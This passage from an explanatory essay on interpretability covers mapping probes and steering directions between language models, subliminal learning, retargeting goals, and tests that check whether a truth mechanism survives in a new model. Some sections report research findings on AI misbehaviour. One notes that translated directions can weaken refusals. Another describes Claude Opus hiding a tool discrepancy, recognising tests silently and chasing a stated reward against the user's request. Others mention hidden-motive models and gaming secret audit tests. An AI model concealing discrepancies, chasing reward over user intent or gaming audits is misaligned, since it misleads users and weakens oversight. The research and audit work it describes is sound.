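The weights $\alpha_{\ell j}$ depend on the prompt and add up to 1 for each target layer. The same function $g$, a matrix followed by a small nonlinear network, translates the mixture for every layer.

They fitted maps in both directions between every pair of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, for 42 ordered pairs. They trained the maps on about 1,000 conversations. To score a map, they translated the activation for a held-out prompt and checked whether the nearest real activation in the target model came from the same prompt.

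They also transferred a probe that detects when a model is about to answer a trivia question wrongly. The probe came from the target model, and they mapped the source model's activations into the target's space. The table gives the range of average scores for pairs of similar size, larger to smaller, and smaller to larger.

| Method | Correct prompt retrieved | AUROC of the transferred probe |
|---|---|---|
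| MATCHA | 81–85% | 0.66–0.69 |
| The same translation, layers paired by relative depth | 69–76% | 0.65–0.66 |
| Command-V (relative depth, linear) | 54–63% | 0.59–0.61 |
| HOT (matches features by their activity) | 3–4% | 0.64–0.65 |

MATCHA was the best method on both measures, and its advantage in retrieval was largest between families. But retrieval was a poor guide to how well the probe would transfer. HOT almost never retrieved the correct prompt, yet its transferred probe did better than Command-V's and nearly as well as the one that used relative depth. A map can lose most of the information that distinguishes prompts and still keep the few directions that a particular probe needs. Presumably, it could also keep most of that information and lose those directions.

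Even the best transferred probe scored below 0.7, which is too low for a monitor. Comparing it with a probe fitted directly on the receiving model would show how much of the shortfall comes from translation. The task may also transfer more easily than truth would. Questions that are hard for one model are often hard for another, so the probe could succeed by recognising difficult questions without detecting the model's own knowledge.

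In the learned correspondences, each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers at roughly the same relative depth. Sudakov and colleagues conclude that layers correspond many to many. Every retrieval score fell when they kept only the most heavily weighted source layer, but they had trained that map to use all the layers. The relative-depth version is a fairer comparison because it was trained with one source layer throughout, and it still did worse. That supports using several layers for translation. But neighbouring layers hold similar activations, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so averaging several could reduce noise even if the underlying mechanism were in one layer.

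### From smaller models to larger siblings

Translation would help developers most if they could study a mechanism in a small model and control it in a large one. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested this on harmful tool calls, such as a request to a recruitment program to exclude applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They estimated a direction associated with such calls in a smaller model, translated it for a larger model and subtracted it from the larger model's activations.

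Steering directions translated from Ministral-3-8B to Ministral-3-14B reduced the share of responses with harmful calls by 7.65 percentage points, and those translated from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.1-70B reduced it by 35.15 points. Random directions of the same strength changed the rate by at most 1.63 points. Qwen has no corresponding result because its models proposed no relevant calls in the set used to choose the steering strength.

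The researchers fitted the maps only on harmless requests, so the Llama result is good evidence that a map can translate a direction for behaviour absent from its training prompts, at least between models in the same family. The size of the effect is less certain, because in an audit the reduction in the 70B model ranged from 12.38 to 38.62 points depending on the AI judge. In a related test on the same model, a direction built from shuffled labels had a larger effect than the translated one, so beating random directions may be too easy a test. The researchers also needed access to the larger model to choose the layer and strength, and directions estimated directly in that model remained competitive.

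The same technique can transfer directions that weaken refusals, so it brings risks as well as uses.

### Translating without paired texts

All these maps rely on pairs of activations from the same prompt. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned a map without such pairs. They worked with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a search engine can find similar texts. Their method, vec2vec, takes one model's vectors for a million passages and another model's vectors for a million different passages.

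It trains translators in both directions to meet several conditions at once. A second network, trained to tell translated vectors from real ones, should fail. A vector translated to the other space and back should return to where it began. Texts whose vectors are close before translation should stay close afterwards. Together, these conditions line up the overall shapes of the two sets of vectors without requiring known pairs of matching vectors.

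When vectors were translated between GTR and Granite, which come from different base networks, the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the correct one 99% of the time. This is impressive evidence of shared structure, but accuracy fell to 51% on medical records, and for translation from GTR to a third model, E5, it fell from 84% to 1%. The average cosine similarity between translated and correct vectors did not reveal that almost total failure, because it only fell from 0.83 to 0.82. Translations into CLIP, whose training included images, retrieved the right text at most 35% of the time. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

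Embedding models are a favourable case for translation because their training rewards all of them for placing similar texts close together. They also have no later layers that use the vector, so a successful translation is not evidence about causal role. Matching shapes without paired examples is also risky for a truth target, because if true and false statements formed mirror-image groups, a translation that swapped them would fit as well as the correct one.

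### Traits that mostly stay within one model

Subliminal learning is the main evidence against treating separately trained models as the same network in different coordinates. In the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025, a teacher model prompted to love owls writes sequences of numbers. Researchers remove anything that refers to owls and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student comes to prefer owls too. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, note that this works mainly when the teacher and student start as the same model.

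If the student were an exact rotation of the teacher's base model, the preference should still transfer. Plain gradient descent gives the same result whether a model is rotated before or after training, so training the rotated model on the numbers would produce a rotated version of the student that prefers owls. If the preference fails to transfer, that suggests the two models differ in more than their coordinates.

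Blank and colleagues explain the effect with steering directions. The owl prompt acts much like adding a vector to the teacher's activations, and the student learns a similar vector. Such a vector makes any model more likely to talk about owls, but its side effects on unrelated text, including numbers, are specific to each model. To test this, they steered Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B toward various traits. Qwen's directions helped it predict number sequences that Qwen had written under the corresponding prompts, while OLMo's directions for the same traits made OLMo worse at predicting those sequences. Each model was steered with its own directions, so a difference in coordinates cannot explain the result.

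Later studies found that the barrier is not absolute. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what teacher and student shared. They counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. For versions of Pythia-160m, they found:

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
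|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer occurred even between Pythia and OLMo. Shared training text can matter more than shared starting weights. Among small OLMo models, the median increase was 3.4 points when teacher and student shared only their training text and 2.1 when they shared only their starting weights. The signal can also be simple, since in Pythia, random sequences that matched only how often the teacher used each number kept 40–92% of the transfer within one model.

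The same gap appears in larger models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on numbers from a Qwen teacher that favored cats named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found a similar pattern for letter counting. A Qwen student improved by 16.8 percentage points after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, while a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

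A failure to transfer doesn't always mean that two models differ. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning depends heavily on the prompt and on fine-tuning only a small set of added weights, and that it vanishes when all the weights are trained. Tang and colleagues dispute the last point because they produced the effect in Pythia with full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues also saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1 when teacher and student were the same model, so a fair test of transfer from Qwen to Llama would also need a Llama teacher.

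These findings are compatible with successful maps, because two models can share the broad arrangement of concepts that a map captures even if the same concept has different side effects in each. A translated truth direction might change the new model's assertions as intended but also change its behaviour on tasks the developer didn't think to check. Bonás and colleagues checked for this on ordinary tool use, where their interventions changed accuracy by between −2.84 and +1.20 points.

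### When the map does the model's work

A working map does not prove that the new model has the mechanism, because a flexible map can compute the missing concept itself. Suppose a new model reads statements such as "Krasnodar is in South Africa" and records two facts. The number $p$ is 1 if the city is Russian and −1 if it is South African, and $q$ is 1 if the statement names Russia and −1 if it names South Africa. The model never compares them, so it has no signal for whether the statement is true. But truth is simply

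$$pq = |p+q| - 1$$

and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. A nonlinear map could therefore produce a perfect truth signal in the old model's space, and the old probe would appear to have found one in the new model.

A linear map could not do this, since no weighted sum of $p$ and $q$ has the right sign in all four cases. It can still overfit, though. With 4,096 numbers in each activation and only 1,000 training prompts, an unrestricted linear map can usually reproduce every training example even when the two models have nothing in common. Testing on new prompts, as Sudakov and colleagues did, reveals overfitting but not the first problem.

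Researchers can test whether a map is computing the concept itself by fitting the same kind of map to a copy of the new model with random weights, or to the new model's input embeddings. If the old probe works about as well there, the map is computing the concept.

Steering is less prone to this problem, because the new model's later layers have to respond to the translated direction. But a direction can also work by making certain words more likely, particularly near the output. Bonás and colleagues intervened at layer 78 of 80 in Llama-3.1-70B, where little computation remains. Using the same map to translate directions built from shuffled labels, and repeating the intervention at earlier layers, would help distinguish a shared mechanism from a shared effect on words.

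### Concepts that ordinary prompts rarely vary

A map learns most about the directions that vary most in its training prompts. If a direction accounts for 0.01% of the variance on ordinary text, a map that misses it can fit almost as well. The maps in *PRISM* kept only the 256 strongest directions of variation in each model, so a weak truth signal could disappear before translation. Bello and colleagues also point out that several maps may fit equally well, and these could translate the same truth direction into different directions.

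A developer can check this by fitting several maps on different samples of text and comparing where each map sends the direction. If the results disagree, the prompts don't determine the translation. She should also measure translation error along the truth direction and on the prompts where the concept matters, since the vec2vec results on medical records show that an average may reveal little.

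Adding true and false statements to the map's training prompts would make activations vary more along the truth direction, but the map could then link the old model's truth signal to anything that separates those statements in the new model. Fitting one map with these statements and another without them would show how much the result depends on them.

### A difference in exactly the concept of interest

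The most serious failure occurs when the new model has lost the concept and has something similar in its place, which a map can hide just as a crosscoder can. Suppose the old model represents truth as $t = \pm 1$, and the new one represents only whether most people would accept the statement, as $a = \pm 1$. If the two agree on 999 of every 1,000 statements, and each is positive half the time, the best linear map predicts

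$$\hat t = 0.998\,a$$

This explains 99.6% of the variance in the old truth signal. The translated probe would then label popular falsehoods as true, and the developer could barely detect the problem from the map's overall error.

Popular falsehoods can again reveal the problem if she keeps them out of the map's training data. If the translated probe still labels them correctly, either the new model contains some information that distinguishes truth from acceptance or the map supplies it. She should also fit a probe directly on the new model and compare its readings with the translated probe's, but she would still need a causal test on that model.

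She could also test the whole procedure on a copy of the new model from which she has removed the truth signal. If the translated probe still seems to work on that copy, its success on the original is little evidence that it detects that signal.

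## Ways of writing a target that can be carried to another model

The truth target specifies one concept and what the model should do with it. A more ambitious proposal is to set a model's goals directly through its internals, which would require much more universality. The alignment researcher John Wentworth called this "Just Retarget the Search" in his 2022 post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*.

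### Retargeting the search

Wentworth makes two assumptions. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, that a wide variety of minds and learning systems will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts if they learn about the same world. For example, trees have so much in common that almost any system that predicts the world would do so more efficiently with a concept of a tree. If the same is true of "what the user intends", a capable AI will have that concept without special training. This hypothesis extends universality to humans as well as networks. The other assumption is that the AI has a general search process, a part that can take in different goals and work out a plan for each.

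Given both, developers would find the AI's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, find the search process, and rewire the search to make this concept its goal. Wentworth claims this would eliminate the problem of an AI learning a different goal from the one its developers intended. Developers would still have to choose the right goal, and he doubts the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could then be fatal. He also expects they would have to repeat the retargeting during training, and would probably have to spell out the goal in the AI's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made.

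The fewer concepts a model shares with us, the harder it is to spell out a goal for it. For example, a model might lack a concept of truth but have concepts for "widely accepted" and "disputed by experts". A developer could then define truth as whatever is widely accepted and undisputed by experts. That definition would exclude many popular misconceptions, but it would still count any popular mistake that experts share as true.

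Critics doubt that the concepts alignment needs are natural abstractions. Humour and love depend partly on how human minds work, so a differently built AI might learn only a rough version of them, good enough to predict what people write. An AI that pursued the rough version might behave well for a while, then go wrong as it learned to make finer distinctions. The 23 language models studied in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) often failed to separate opposed moral categories, which is some evidence for this worry. Truth depends less on human psychology than love does, so it is probably a better candidate for a natural abstraction.

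The argument over the second assumption is mostly about efficiency. One critic, in the comments on the post, points out that no model can compare $10^{100}$ plans. If it compares ten, the quality of the chosen plan depends mostly on whatever suggested those ten, and changing the goal of the search may not change the suggestions. Another critic gives the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with shortcuts specific to winning. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, those shortcuts would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

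Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. Straight-line distance, for instance, helps with finding a route between any two points in a maze. He adds that people clearly have a retargetable search, since the same person can find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and then moderate an online debate. But this example supports his claim only for short-term tasks. Someone who takes on a job for an afternoon keeps her long-term aims, which seem to lie in many habits, attachments and principles, and it is hard to see what one would edit to replace them all.

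Retargeting also needs very good tools. As one commenter notes, an overseer could still benefit from crude tools that only show when a model is thinking about pathogens, but couldn't use them to rewire the model's goal. The truth target is less demanding because it needs one concept and a connection from that concept to the model's assertions, but no search process.

### Four drafts of the truth target

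How much universality the truth target needs depends on its wording. A draft that refers to a location might read: "Neuron 1,203 in layer 14 must be active whenever the model asserts something." It works in a new model only if the same neuron plays the same role, which is very unlikely with a new seed. After fine-tuning, the neuron is probably still in place, but the developer has to check again what activates it and what it affects, since GPT-2's name-mover heads stayed in place while their roles reversed. A model can also easily satisfy this draft by accident, because a neuron that fires on every declarative sentence, true or false, would meet it.

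A second draft uses a direction and a learned map: "Translate the new model's activation into the old model's space. The result must have a positive dot product with the vector $v$ whenever the model asserts something." The two models no longer need the same coordinates, but they must arrange the relevant concepts similarly enough for a simple map to translate them. If the new model lacks the concept, a flexible map may supply it, which defeats the draft's purpose.

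After an update, the developer has to refit the map and recheck the threshold. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations. If fine-tuning adds the same vector $\beta$ to every activation and the map has not changed, each reading shifts by a constant. For example, a shift of 3 moves readings of 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones to 5 and 1. The probe still ranks every true statement above every false one, so its AUROC is still 1, but the false statements now pass a threshold of 0.

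A target can also be written as a recipe, which doesn't need the map: "Fit a linear probe on these labelled statements, in which truth often conflicts with popular opinion, with the prompt's instructions and with the answer the model is about to give. Every assertion must get a positive score." This works only if the same data pick out the same property in each model. That isn't guaranteed, since one recipe gave a useful truth probe in Llama 3.3 and a mostly reversed one in Gemma 4. After each update, developers have to refit the probe, rerun the conflict tests and check that the labels are still right, because some facts change. The target also fails its purpose if the probe finds a truth signal that the model represents but doesn't use, because the model could then choose its assertions for entirely different reasons, and they would still get positive scores whenever they happened to be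 true.

The most abstract draft describes an internal quantity by its causal role: "The model must have an internal quantity that follows truth even where truth conflicts with popular opinion or with what the model is about to say. Altering it must change the conclusions the model draws, and reversing it must reverse at least 95% of the model's assertions. Every assertion must agree with it." This draft can be carried to any model that has such a quantity, whatever its layer or form. But the wording doesn't specify where to find the quantity, so the developer has to repeat every experiment after every update.

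If this draft of the target lacked its first requirement, no model could violate it. A signal for the answer the model is about to give would qualify, since reversing that signal reverses the assertion, and everything the model asserts, including lies, agrees with it. Even the full draft permits true statements that mislead by omission.

### What a looser wording costs

If every model that meets a strict description also meets a looser one, loosening the description can add models, both intended and unintended, but can't remove any. The table uses invented numbers for three versions of an imperfect test applied to 100 retrained models. Half of the models assert what they represent as true, and the other half assert what most people would accept.

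| What must drive the model's assertions | Truthful models that pass | Other models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| A truth signal in neuron 1,203 of layer 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Any signal that follows truth where it conflicts with popular opinion | 45 | 5 |
| Any signal that separates ordinary true and false statements | 50 | 50 |

A model that passes the second version has a $45/50$, or 90%, probability of being truthful. For a model that passes the third, the probability is still 50%, the same as before the test.

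A developer can safely loosen a target's wording by removing details that don't matter to her, such as the order of the neurons, but not details that separate the mechanism she wants from one she doesn't. For example, a target that names only the abstract algorithm for addition no longer distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. It is therefore sensible to list the wrong mechanisms first, then loosen the wording as far as possible while still excluding each of them. For truth, the list would include popular acceptance, obedience to the prompt, the planned answer and the beliefs of a character the model is playing.

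### Several mechanisms that fit one description

Even a careful description may fit more than one mechanism inside a single model. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual interpretability tests make an explanation identifiable. They used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively, trained on tasks such as XOR, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

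A small network shows how the ambiguity arises. Let $h_1 = a + 2b$, $h_2 = 2a + b$ and $y = |h_1 - h_2|$:

| $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If we count $h_1$ as on above 0.5 and $h_2$ as on above 2.5, then $h_1$ computes "a or b", $h_2$ computes "a and b", and the output is on when $h_1$ is on and $h_2$ is off. If we instead put both thresholds at 1.5, $h_1$ copies $b$, $h_2$ copies $a$, and the output is on when they differ. Both readings fit all four inputs.

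Patching refutes both readings here. On the input (1, 1), replacing $h_1$ with its value from (1, 0) gives $|1-3| = 2$, so the output is on, but the first reading predicts off. On (0, 0), replacing $h_2$ with its value from (0, 1) gives 1, but the second reading predicts 0.

But patching doesn't always leave a single explanation, or rule out every wrong one. In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. When they repeated this with many networks and all the algorithms they could enumerate, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Widening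 the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700.

Some of these explanations probably differ only trivially, for instance by a connection that has no effect. Networks trained on several tasks at once also had fewer explanations, which is mildly encouraging for language models. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

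They also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to let us predict and control the model. That may be enough for a steering direction that a developer can test on the cases where she'll use it. It is less reassuring for the truth target, which she wants for statements she can't test, because two explanations that agree on every tested statement can disagree on others. Having many valid explanations also distorts comparisons between models. If each model has hundreds, a researcher who looks for a match will probably find one, while two researchers who each pick an explanation independently may conclude that the models differ.

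### Rerunning the whole recipe on each model

One way to need less universality is to build a fresh tool for every model and compare only what the tools report. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this at Anthropic with tools that report in English. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both built from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor reads only the description and predicts the activation, $\hat h(z)$. Training reduces the average of

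$$\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

so the verbaliser earns more reward for descriptions that preserve more of the activation. The autoencoders for three Claude models ended up explaining 60–80% of the variance.

The models don't need to share directions, or even features, for a developer to compare such descriptions. What has to recur is the ability of a copy of the model to learn to put its own activations into words. (The training starts with summaries written by another Claude model, because without them the descriptions came out as nonsense.)

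In one case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it saw the tool's result, and a separate method supported this. Opus's answer matched its own calculation, so it would probably meet the truth target, but it would have given a user a false idea of what the tool returned.

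The researchers also checked their readings against baselines. Descriptions in which the model seemed to recognise a test turned up in 4% of ordinary coding transcripts, and in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Opus never voiced suspicion. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus gave even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned the edited text back into activations and steered Opus with the difference. This made Opus give more odd numbers than steering with a random vector did.

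For the truth target, the main danger is that the verbaliser, itself a language model, might draw on its own knowledge. Given an activation for a statement that puts Krasnodar in South Africa, it might add that the statement is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility in general terms, and they found that many specific claims in the descriptions were false. The descriptions also depend on the layer. In a model trained to have a hidden motive, those from an autoencoder just before the midpoint often mentioned the motive, while those from one two-thirds of the way through didn't.

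The method also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. An old autoencoder may still work after the model is fine-tuned. The researchers report good transfer between fine-tuned versions but say they didn't study this carefully.

### Training the sameness in

Developers can also train the new model to resemble the old one, so that they don't have to hope for a resemblance. Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, run the same inputs through a fixed teacher and the student they are training, and minimise

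$$\alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\big(1 - \mathrm{CKA}\big)$$

The first term is the student's error on its own task. The second is small when the pairs of inputs that produce similar activations at a chosen layer of the student are the same pairs that do so in the teacher. Because CKA compares only these similarities, the two models can have different sizes, architectures and tasks.

In the main experiments, teacher models learned to sort images into 10 categories despite blur, noise and other damage, while student models learned 100 categories from clean images only. BIRD raised the students' accuracy on a mixture of clean and damaged images by an average of 4.5 percentage points. This closed 32.6% of the gap to students trained directly on damaged images, compared with 16.2% for the next best method. BIRD could also improve a student 25 times the size of its teacher.

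The early results for language models were mixed. With GPT-2 small as the teacher, adding BIRD to ordinary training on the teacher's answers helped both larger GPT-2 models on science questions. On a commonsense test it helped one and hurt the other, and on yes/no questions neither method helped. In the final version, published at ICLR in 2026, Pogoncheff and Beyeler also report that BIRD improves safety training in language models when combined with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Li and colleagues likewise found that changing how models represent moral categories made the models more robust to adversarial prompts.

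BIRD would not automatically preserve a truth signal. In the earlier example, two models had a CKA of 0.99 although only one had a truth signal, so the second term of the loss would be 0.01, and training would do little to restore the missing signal. The developer would need batches of statements that differ mainly in truth. Rotation also leaves CKA unchanged, so even after successful training she would have to refit her probe. Pogoncheff and Beyeler warn that a misaligned teacher can pass on its faults. A teacher that represents popular falsehoods as true would train the student to do the same.

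After such training, a high CKA is weak evidence that the mechanism carried over, because the training directly optimised CKA. The developer needs a test that the training did not optimise.

### An acceptance test for a new model

The following test combines controls that researchers have used separately. It is not an established standard, and its thresholds are only illustrative. It applies to the recipe and causal-role drafts together.

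| Step | For the truth target | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Find the mechanism again | Refit the probe, choosing the layer on one half of the statements | AUROC below 0.95 on the other half |
| Compare with a null baseline | Repeat the whole search with shuffled labels, and on a copy of the model with random weights | Any of 100 shuffled searches, or the random copy, does as well |
| Test where truth and the expected output differ | Use statements where truth conflicts with popular opinion, with instructions, with the planned answer or with a character's beliefs | Any error among 59 statements of one kind |
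| Intervene | Reverse the signal, then reverse random directions of the same strength | Reversing the signal changes under 95% of assertions or leaves later conclusions unchanged, or a random direction changes over 5% |

The developer should write down the last column before she runs anything, because otherwise she can explain away each disappointing result as a problem with the test. Gupta and colleagues wrote theirs down beforehand in the hint-following study, which makes it much easier to judge which of their claims to trust.

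The null baseline has to repeat the whole search because trying many options produces good scores by luck. With 60 layers and ten wordings of the prompt, there are 600 probes. If they were all unrelated to truth and to each other, the best would still get about 65% right on 100 statements, half of them true.

The figure of 59 comes from the fact that a probe with a true accuracy of 95% would get that many statements in a row right with a probability of $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. We can therefore conclude from a perfect score on 59 statements, with the usual 95% confidence, that the probe's accuracy is above 95% on statements of that kind. For a threshold of 90%, a perfect score on 29 statements would be enough.

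Jayabahu's secret-bit game shows why the fourth step, the intervention on assertions, is needed. A probe read the correct answer perfectly, but adding the truth direction corrected almost none of the lies. If reversing the direction had just as little effect, the model would pass the third step and fail the fourth. A signal for the planned answer would pass the fourth step but fail the third wherever the planned answer was false.

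The test must also be able to fail a bad model. To check this, the developer can fine-tune a copy of the new model to assert popular falsehoods, run the same test on it, and check every assertion against the signal. If no assertion fails, a pass is only weak evidence that the real model is good.

A failed test may only mean that the recipe missed the signal, but the developer can't rely on her target in that model until she finds the signal.

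### Mechanisms as evidence for auditors

People outside the company that built a model sometimes need such a test. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, argue that auditors, certification bodies, insurers and buyers need evidence about a model's internals as well as its outputs. The paper suggests standardised intervention tests to confirm that a circuit behaves consistently across versions of a model. An insurer could then examine how robust the safety-critical circuits are, and a buyer could write requirements about them into a contract.

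Sengupta and colleagues' position paper, from a company laboratory, makes proposals but reports no experiments. They themselves cite Méloux and colleagues' results on identifiability and the inconsistency of features between training runs, and they warn of "explanation theater", meaning persuasive accounts that fail under scrutiny. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, similarly concludes that internal features can't serve as governance evidence without validation, causal tests and methods that scale across model families. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), current governance efforts rarely specify how anyone would use an understanding of a model's mechanisms.

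Checking consistency between versions is sound, but the result depends on what the certificate specifies. If it had listed particular attention heads, Pythia-160m would have failed when a different head took over as its name mover. A certificate that required only the presence of a truth signal would not detect that the signal had lost its influence. A useful certificate would have to specify the mechanism's role and the size of its effect, and someone would have to repeat the test after each update for it to remain valid.

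Behavioural tests avoid most of this trouble because an auditor can put the same questions to any model without finding anything inside it. For questions with known answers, these tests take less work than mechanistic ones and carry over to other models almost automatically. Mechanistic evidence is worth the extra work mainly for questions whose answers the auditor can't check. Even then, she has to assume that a signal that tracked the truth on the conflicts she could label also tracks it on those she couldn't. She would also have to keep some of the labelled conflicts secret, because a developer who trained on them could produce a model that passes the test without meeting the target.
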